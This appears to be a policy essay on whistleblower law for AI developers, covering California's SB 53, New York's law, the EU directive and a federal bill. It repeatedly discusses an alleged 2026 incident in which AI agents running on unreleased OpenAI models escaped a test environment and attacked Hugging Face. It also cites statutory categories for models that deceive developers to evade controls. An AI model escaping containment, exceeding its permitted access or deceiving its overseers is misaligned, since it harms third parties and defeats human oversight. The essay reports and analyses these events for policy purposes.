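# How regulators can encourage employees of AI developers to report concerns

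## Why regulators want to hear from employees of AI developers

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by a current or former worker. Regulators in finance, nuclear power and aviation have relied on it for decades. Since about 2024, lawmakers have been working out how to use it for AI developers, the companies that train large AI models. The best-known developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, carry out research and act on computer networks with little supervision. "Regulator" here means any public authority that makes or enforces rules for AI developers. In the United States, that is often a state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who can investigate a company and take it to court.

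Regulators want to hear from employees because most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from its developer. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, developers release most of the available information about their practices, whether by choice, by custom or because a law requires it. They don't release very much. On a 2024 index that the report used, major developers scored on average 47% for openness about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Those scores are two years old but give a rough baseline.

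### What employees can see

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a document describing its tests, and outside researchers can then try the model themselves. Neither reveals much about what happened before release, or about models that the company uses only internally. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers hold and could pass to governments, including current and upcoming training runs, signs of dangerous capabilities, near misses, and occasions when the company's own safety procedures failed or were not followed. Public records of AI accidents do not fill this gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports at the time, but it covered tangible harms from systems already in use and left out near misses.

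Some problems, such as a skipped test, are visible only to insiders. A company's published safety policy sets out which tests it has promised to run, but the people who were there know whether anyone ran them before a particular launch, or rushed them and ignored the results.

Unreleased models have already caused trouble. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) escaped from OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The agents ran on experimental models that the public could not use. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed that November, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed"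 signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were escaping and misusing other people's computers. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) puts the alleged number of escapes at more than 80.

These are allegations, not findings, and they leave open whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If OpenAI ignored them, somebody there had noticed them and could have told someone else, but if everyone missed them, no rule about reporting would have helped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

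The case for employee reports is stronger after an incident, when at least some staff know about it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The three writers help AI whistleblowers for a living or have worked inside a frontier lab, so they are not neutral. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged the delay, saying "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." During those weeks, an employee who knew about the incident could have reported it to the authorities.

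### The path of a report

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer reads the logs of a test on an unreleased model and sees that the model connected to a server outside the test environment. The connection may be harmless, but the engineer mentions it to a manager. That is already an *internal report*, meaning a concern that an employee raises inside the company, whether with a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. Most concerns presumably end there, and should, because the manager can stop the test the same afternoon.

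But this manager has a launch date to meet and tells the engineer to drop the matter. The engineer then turns to the company's *internal channel*, its procedure for receiving and answering internal reports. A good channel gives the decision to someone other than the manager and keeps a record. Since the beginning of 2026, California has required certain AI companies to run channels that accept anonymous reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

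If weeks pass without an answer, the engineer may take the concern outside the company by making an *external report*. In this text, an external report goes to a public authority unless stated otherwise. The authority's officials then begin *intake*, which means they receive the report, sort it from the others, check it and reply.

The press is usually the last place employees take a concern, and the most public. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026), a law-review article first published in 2019, recounts the case of Christopher Wylie, who revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and several federal inquiries followed his disclosure. Publicity can therefore be effective, but it can also spread trade secrets or details of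 unfixed security flaws, which is one reason regulators would rather receive reports themselves.

Real cases do not always go through these stages in order. An employee may go straight to the regulator because the manager is the problem, or may say nothing for fear of *retaliation*. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or any other harm done to someone because they reported. Staff at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in company shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

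A *protected disclosure* is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who made it, what it was about and who received it, and the rules vary by statute. Many statutes also apply a *reasonable-belief standard*, which protects reporters who turn out to be wrong if their belief was reasonable given what they knew. Under this standard, the engineer who reported the mysterious server would still be protected if it turned out to be part of the test.

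It is uncertain how well American law would protect this engineer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers a similar hypothetical, in which an OpenAI employee foresaw the escape to Hugging Face and warned a government body beforehand, and concludes that it is unclear whether current law would have covered the warning.

### What it means to encourage reporting

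A regulator cannot order employees to notice problems, but it has roughly five ways to change how much they risk by speaking up and how likely speaking up is to achieve anything.

- It can require companies to provide an internal channel.
- It can protect reporters, by punishing retaliation and by striking down contracts that deter employees from reporting.
- It can pay them. A *whistleblower award* is a payment from a public authority to a reporter, usually a share of the penalty collected.
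- It can invite reports directly.
- It can inspect how a company treats employees who raise concerns. Without this a company may have a channel that satisfies the rules on paper and that nobody dares to use.

Regulators can invite reports with little effort and without waiting for a new statute. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that the appeal named no company or investigation. The state's main law on frontier AI had not yet taken effect, so James cited laws already in force on data security, privacy, hacking and fraud.

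Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California study, that whistleblower protection makes the law easier to enforce and gives government access to information about risks. Financial regulators mostly want evidence for enforcement from their informants. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes whistleblower programmes as a possible "force multiplier", since a rule on testing or disclosure has more effect when a company knows that its staff may reveal a breach. This is plausible, especially for a law like California's SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify them. But the same paper acknowledges that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist in any industry.

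Information about risks matters more in AI than in an industry like banking, because the rules for AI are new and limited. An employee may be able to tell a regulator about a danger that no rule yet addresses.

### Employee reports and company incident reports

Companies have their own reporting duties, which are easily confused with whistleblowing. Under SB 53, a developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to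 Enforce RAISE Act*.

When a company reports an incident, its own managers and lawyers decide whether the event meets the definition and how to describe it. The definition leaves them some discretion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists four kinds of incident under SB 53. One is loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this increases catastrophic risk. If a model escapes without hurting anyone, the incident might count under the rule on deception, or might not count at all.

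An employee can report a concern before anything has gone wrong. An employee can also report on the company's conduct, including a decision that some event did not qualify as an incident. Because the duty to report incidents is legally binding, a company that fails to report one breaks the law, and the Institute for Law & AI reasons that an employee who reveals the failure therefore has whistleblower protection. Regulators have reason to want this check. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance with mandatory incident reporting has been low in some other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

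IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, quotes a provision of the RAISE Act that lets members of the public, as well as developers, report a critical safety incident to the state. The report must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. An employee could presumably file one too, but being allowed to file a report does not by itself protect the employee from being dismissed for it.

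### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which brought the question of how AI employees could raise concerns to a wide public. TIME reported that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

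The signatories wanted four commitments from the companies:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also speak to the public so long as they protected trade secrets.
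4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious because it would permit some leaks. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

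In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI developers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no statute to point to, unlike one who reports fraud. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues drew on a survey of protections in several jurisdictions and found the same focus on violations of law. Their example was a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be risky and break a promise but still be legal. They suggested that policymakers consider protecting reports about a broader range of conduct. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some reports of catastrophic risk as well as reports of lawbreaking.

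The letter was a request to companies for voluntary promises. By late 2026 several public authorities had a part in the matter:

- California's Attorney General monitors the AI industry's compliance with state law, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes, and has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.
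- California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that developers must file.
- New York's Attorney General runs the portal for workers' reports and is hiring a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, while an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will take the companies' incident reports.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, whose whistleblower provisions build on an older EU directive.

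### Will there be fewer witnesses?

All of these arrangements assume that a person was in a position to notice a problem. That assumption may become less reliable as AI developers hand more of their research to AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation could lead companies to employ fewer human researchers, and that those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code needed to spot errors. In the extreme case, a handful of people would decide whether to build and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems may produce more work than people can review long before they produce work that experts could not understand.

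Neither work applies the point to whistleblowing, but it applies there too. If fewer people are involved in the work, fewer could report a concern, and an anonymous report is easier to trace because the company has fewer suspects. It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, since both works describe what could happen, and an engineer who supervises a hundred agents might see more of the company's research than one who used to run a single experiment. If OpenAI's account is right, the Hugging Face attack fits the worry, because hundreds of agents were at work for days and OpenAI heard about it from the victim. But this is only one incident, and the account comes from a company that California is suing over it.

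## Deciding who may report, what they may report and to whom

A law protects a report only if the person reporting, the subject and the recipient all qualify. A law that lets almost anyone report can therefore still protect very few reports if it narrowly limits what they may report.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a useful case for comparing who may report, what they may report and to whom under different laws. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the model was undergoing cybersecurity evaluations when it broke out of its test environment and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Such an environment is meant to let a model attempt attacks without affecting anyone else's computers.

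Suppose three people at the developer had suspected beforehand that this could happen. A safety engineer who runs the evaluations has watched the model probe the limits of its environment. An infrastructure engineer who looks after the servers thinks one of their outside connections is badly secured. A self-employed tester, whom the company pays directly, has noticed gaps in the logs. None of them has proof or knows of an actual escape. All three work in California unless the text says otherwise.

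### Who may report

The simplest rule covers every employee, as California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does across all industries. Nobody can predict who will notice a problem, and under this rule employees don't have to work out whether their job is covered. In the example, a good estimate of the danger requires both the safety engineer's knowledge of how the model behaves and the infrastructure engineer's knowledge of where the environment is weak.

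SB 53 gives extra protection to a smaller group, which it calls covered employees. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents cover loss of control that kills or injures someone, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception that raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. For whistleblowers, the term also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this causes death, injury or loss of property.

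SB 53 has a second, slightly narrower definition for the incidents that companies must report, under which stolen weights count only if somebody dies or is hurt. The wider definition for whistleblowers could cover many more staff. The Institute for Law & AI reasons that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that weights are stolen and property lost. On a narrower reading, the law covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. The infrastructure engineer may not find out whether she is covered until a court decides. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments to the bill.

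Employees may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer. The law covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute counted only two companies publicly known to meet this threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

Neither California law covers contractors. This is a large gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models or attack them to find weaknesses. The Institute suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are employees, but few people would want to risk their income by relying on that argument.

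New York's Labor Law section 740 covers independent contractors and former employees as well as current staff. So would the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress. Former employees have often seen as much as current staff. The company can no longer fire them, but it can still hurt them by withholding shares or blocking their next job.

Even S. 1792 would not protect some outside testers, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that researchers at independent evaluation organisations often test a model under an unpaid partnership with its developer. Such a researcher might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results, but would have no protection against the developer, which is neither their employer nor their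 client. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, would extend it to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

In the United States, a similar problem arose with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud at listed companies. Gitau and colleagues recount that Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, the senators who wrote its whistleblower provision, objected when the Labor Department's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company, though the account gives no exact number and the senators were arguing for a broader reading. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the law also covers contractors' employees. The episode shows how a definition of "employee" can defeat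 a case before anyone considers its substance.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects the widest range of people. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. SB 53 has no such protection, which the Institute thinks matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive works through national laws, so a whistleblower has to rely on the relevant country's version.

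### What they may report

Section 1102.5, like many laws, protects only reports of lawbreaking. This limit lets employees and courts check a report against the law, and lets the regulator bring a case based on it.

SB 53 made this older law more useful by giving companies new legal duties, whose breach employees can report. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. Any employee, even one who is not "covered", can therefore report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a breach of law. The framework must also describe how the company manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

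So the infrastructure engineer's protection could depend on how the company worded its own framework. If the company promised a security review of every test environment and skipped one, the engineer can report a breach. But if it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the engineer may be unable to identify a definite breach.

The alternative is to protect reports of danger as well. SB 53 does this for covered employees, but only if the danger results from a *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

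1. The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

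An escape from a test environment is the right kind of incident to report, but the threshold for harm is hard to meet. Someone who foresaw an attack on a software platform would have to explain how it might have led to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even damage on that scale might not qualify if it were purely financial, because the report must show a specific and substantial danger "to the public health or safety".

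The Institute also objects that the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths and might exclude a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over several incidents. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large.

New York's threshold is much lower. Section 740 protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", which the Institute reads as covering significant harm to even one person. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used almost the same phrase for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But that act covers only government employees.

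S. 1792 would extend this standard to private AI companies and also protect reports of dangers to national security. It would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A leaky test environment would fall under the theft provision only if someone could obtain the model through the leak.

However, the bill protects a report of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than a report of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues object that the employee would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite almost any response in its defence. There is a case for giving a company the chance to fix a problem before an outsider steps in. But taken literally, the wording might not protect the safety engineer's first warning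 to a manager, because the company would not yet have failed to respond. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would remove this obstacle to the early warnings that the law is supposed to encourage.

They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current draft, an engineer who reports that a developer has broken SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection.

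The EU directive covers breaches of law, which it defines broadly to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. But it exempts research and testing on a model before release, so a warning about an experimental model might not concern a breach.

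### How sure the reporter has to be

Laws set different standards for a reporter's belief. *Good faith* means that the person honestly believes the report. The reasonable-belief standard also requires that someone with the same information and training could sensibly have believed it. An engineer who concludes from one strange sentence in a log that a model is planning to escape may honestly believe it, but the belief is easier to call reasonable if the log also shows repeated attempts to reach an outside server.

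Section 1102.5, section 740, SB 53 and S. 1792 all use some form of reasonable-belief test. The EU directive requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when reported. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes S. 1792 as requiring only good faith, but the bill's text refers to what the person "reasonably believes".

SB 53 uses both standards. A covered employee may use the company's anonymous internal channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had "reasonable cause" for that belief. The Institute points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as intended, lose anonymity, be fired, and have no claim under SB 53 if their belief was honest but not reasonable. A legislature could fix this by protecting good-faith reports inside the company, where a false alarm may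 waste no more than a few hours' work, and keeping the stricter test for reports to the authorities.

The laws also differ in what the employee must believe. In New York, the safety engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a substantial danger, while SB 53 requires reasonable grounds to believe there is an enormous danger of a particular kind. SB 53 does not specify how probable the disaster has to be, and for a new kind of model the probability may be impossible to calculate.

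### Whom they may tell

All five laws cover reports to a manager. California and the EU also let employees go straight to the authorities. New York normally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or a likely cover-up. Telling the employer first gives the company a chance to act, but it also alerts a dishonest manager that the employee may go to the authorities.

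An employee's protection can also depend on which authority they tell. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General or to "a federal authority". It does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office takes reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, but only about breaches of law. A safety engineer who warned the Office of Emergency Services about a lawful but catastrophic risk might therefore not be protected. Legislators could easily fix this by adding the office to SB 53's list.

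Legislatures can hold hearings and change the law, which is useful when no rule addresses the danger. S. 1792 would protect reports to any member or committee of Congress, and New York's definition of a public body includes Congress and state legislatures. SB 53 does not list the state legislature as a recipient, although the Attorney General may pass reports on to it. Under section 1102.5, an employee may give information to a public body that is conducting an inquiry.

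Reports to private auditors are a harder case, and one that is becoming more relevant. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Two of the federal bills it describes would also rely on independent organisations to check models. An auditor can do little about falsified test results unless an employee reports the falsification. Yet SB 53 protects internal reports only if they are made to a person with authority over the employee or to another covered employee, and an outside auditor is normally neither. S. 1792 would protect a report to someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, which might include a hired auditor. A legislature that relies on private auditors could name them as recipients of protected reports.

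None of the four American laws and bills lists the press as a recipient of protected reports. Article 15 of the EU directive protects public disclosure if the person has already reported to the authorities without getting appropriate action in time. It also protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little chance of working. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to protect public disclosure on similar conditions, with an exception for classified information. Otherwise, they argue, employees who get no result through official channels must either stay silent or give up all protection. The conditions are worth having because public disclosure can give information to attackers.

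### The three workers under each law

The table shows how these rules apply to the three workers before July 2026. The rows for New York and the EU show what would apply if the workers had worked there instead.

| Law | Safety engineer | Infrastructure engineer | Contract tester | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for dangers that break no law | Yes, with reasonable cause to see a danger on the catastrophic scale | Uncertain: the job may not count as covered, and the same scale applies | No | A manager, a covered colleague with power to act, the state Attorney General, a federal authority |
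| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law, including SB 53 | Same as the safety engineer | No, unless a court treats the tester as an employee | A manager, a colleague with power to act, a government agency, a public body holding an inquiry |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes, with a reasonable belief in a breach of law or a substantial and specific public danger | Same as the safety engineer | Same as the safety engineer | A supervisor and, usually after that, a public body, including a legislature |
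| EU directive | Not through the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Since then, yes, with reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach | Same as the safety engineer | Same as the safety engineer | The internal channel, the competent authorities, the EU AI Office, and the public on strict conditions |
| S. 1792 | No, because it was only a bill. If enacted, yes, subject to the "failure to appropriately respond" wording | Same as the safety engineer | Same as the safety engineer, because the developer pays the tester | A supervisor, a colleague with power to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

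In California, the tester probably had no protection under either statute for telling anyone, including the manager. A tester doing the same job in New York would have had a reasonable claim, though a court might ask whether an attack on another company's servers endangers public health or safety, or only property.

The California answers could be different for an employee who had seen any of the earlier escapes that the state alleges. That employee might have been able to report a breach of the laws against hacking without having to predict a catastrophe.

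### The federal bills in December 2026

Six senators, three from each party, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. A year later, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed no further action. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats that bill as one that must pass.

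Negotiators released a compromise text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it draws on the version that the committee approved on 16 June and the one that the House passed on 22 July. The committee's announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers, and neither do the section headings in the first two titles of the U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which deal with procurement and research. A labour provision could still be in a later title or in the division called "Other Matters", so anyone who needs to rely on the amendment would need to check those parts to find out whether it was kept.

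The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also contained whistleblower protections. But it would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release on 4 June. The draft could have left employees in California worse off despite its new federal protections, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

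By December, other bills had become the leading proposals. Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal proposals on frontier AI (SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER), none of which would override stronger state laws. Trahan is behind the revised FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one. The Hugging Face attack has already influenced this debate. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include language on containing AI models.

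### The case for narrow coverage

There are some good arguments for California's choice to protect a small group for a small class of dangers. The Institute, a critic of the law's limits, accepts that staff who manage catastrophic risks are likely to understand them best. An engineer from another team might mistake a planned test for a model's escape. Mistaken reports take up the time of the regulator, which may have few AI specialists, and of the safety staff who have to answer its questions. A high threshold also keeps ordinary disagreements about products from turning into legal disputes.

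Secrecy is another reason to limit who may report. The more people who have a legal right to take trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws outside the company, the more likely some of that information is to reach someone who should not have it.

The argument about expertise works less well for the Hugging Face attack. The model got out through a previously unknown flaw, and the people who run the servers may be more likely to suspect such a flaw than the people who study the model. The casualty threshold, which also applies to safety engineers, does not select for expertise either. An expert who knows how uncertain these forecasts are may be less willing than a novice to predict 50 deaths. The Institute's worry that the threshold will deter people from reporting is a prediction, as is the fear of a flood of false alarms. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an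 annual anonymised report on disclosures by covered employees, which may give some idea of how many there are but will not count people who kept quiet because they were unsure whether the law covered them.

The need to protect secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive reports than to limit who may make them. A confidential report to the Attorney General exposes far less than a newspaper article, whoever the source is. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. With safeguards like these, a legislature could protect employees, contractors and outside evaluators who report a substantial and specific danger to a manager or a regulator, while keeping strict conditions for going to the press. The regulator would probably receive more mistaken reports, but discarding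 those is better than never hearing a contract tester's warning.

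## Requiring a reporting channel inside the company

In both California and the EU, the law can protect a safety engineer who tells a manager about an insecure test environment. That is little help if the manager wants the test to go ahead. Both jurisdictions therefore require some companies to run an internal reporting channel, so that the engineer can tell someone else in the company.

Companies have their own reasons to want a channel. *AI Companies*, the campaign page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI developers, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, because a well-run company may attract more reports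 and also break fewer rules, but it suggests that a high number of reports doesn't mean a company is badly run.

### What SB 53 and the EU directive require

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have a channel. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of just one such developer, OpenAI, though there are probably more now. Illinois's SB 315 has a matching requirement. The EU directive applies to companies in any industry with 50 or more workers, so it covers any AI developer with a sizeable European subsidiary.

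| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the channel | Covered employees | All the company's workers, and others if the company chooses |
| Anonymous reports | The company must accept them | Each country decides |
| Who handles reports | Left to the company, which must provide a "reasonable internal process" | An impartial person or department |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline | Within seven days |
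| News for the reporter | An update every month | Feedback within three months of the acknowledgement |
| Board | Officers and directors see reports and responses every quarter, except anyone a report accuses | No requirement |
| Records | No requirement for these reports | A record of every report, for no longer than necessary |
| Notice to staff | A permanent workplace notice, or a written notice every year that staff acknowledge | Clear information on how to report to the authorities |

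California's law guarantees anonymity and involves the board, while the EU's requires someone impartial to handle reports and the company to keep a record of them. A company with staff in both places could meet both laws with one channel.

SB 53 does little to punish a company that never builds the required reporting channel. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the fines of up to $1 million are for breaches of the publication and incident-reporting rules and of the company's own safety framework. The channel requirement is in the Labor Code, where the Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a large frontier developer, which earns more than $500 million a year.

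Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Anonymity may therefore be the only protection for someone whose worry is honest but poorly founded. The ban on retaliation also lists the people an employee may tell, and the list does not mention the channel. A compliance officer with authority to investigate would probably count as one of those people, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the law as protecting people who are entitled to use the channel. Still, a legislature could remove the doubt by adding the channel to the list.

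### What each design choice does

The most important choice is who receives reports, because that person can suppress them. Companies often choose their own lawyers, which is risky. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass complaints to the government. The company might also invoke attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of the report out of a later court case.

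A compliance team has less of a conflict of interest, but may not be able to understand a model's test logs. The people who can often work on the team the report is about. A sensible rule would bar anyone responsible for the disputed decision from handling the report, and let the handler consult an expert from another team or from outside the company. SB 53 has no such rule. The directive comes closer by requiring impartiality, but an impartial handler may still be an employee whose salary depends on the same executives.

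An anonymous channel also needs two-way contact so that investigators can ask the reporter questions. Typically, an outside firm runs a website where the reporter writes a message and receives a case number and a password. The investigator posts questions there, such as which test run the report is about, and the reporter logs in to answer them. SB 53 does not mention two-way contact, but a company can hardly send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter without it.

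Even if a reporting channel hides an employee's identity, the content of the report may reveal it. If only three people watched a test, a detailed account of it narrows the possible authors to those three.

Deadlines help employees know when to stop waiting, since they otherwise can't easily tell a slow investigation from an ignored report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the monthly updates allow an employee who finds the response inadequate to pursue the matter, outside the company if necessary. But both laws set deadlines only for the company's replies, not for fixing the problem.

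Reports to the board make it harder for executives to claim later that they never knew about a concern. The required quarterly reports also show directors how well the channel is working. How much directors learn depends on whether staff pass on employees' full reports or a one-line summary of each. SB 53 requires the company to share the "disclosures and responses", which suggests more than a count, but it does not specify how much detail is enough. Withholding a report from a director it accuses is a useful safeguard, though the director's colleagues will still see the report and may tell the director about it.

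Records of reports let an employee prove that the company received a warning and let the company prove that it acted. They also contain names and technical details that a careless or hostile reader could misuse, so the directive limits how long companies may keep them. SB 53 does not require companies to keep records of these reports, which will make it difficult for California's Attorney General to check whether a company sent its monthly updates.

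Finally, staff have to know that the channel exists. In AIWI's interviews with current and former staff and contractors of frontier AI companies, a large share did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually distrustful. But the interviewees' report that some staff were uncomfortable asking about the procedure is easy to believe. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on it. If a company sends everyone the same notice, as SB 53 allows, nobody has to ask.

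### What AI developers offer now

AIWI is one of two outside groups that grade the companies' channels. Its campaign, which began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, asks AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and grades them only on how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, outsiders can read the policy. At Level 2, the company also publishes results, such as the numbers of reports and retaliation complaints.

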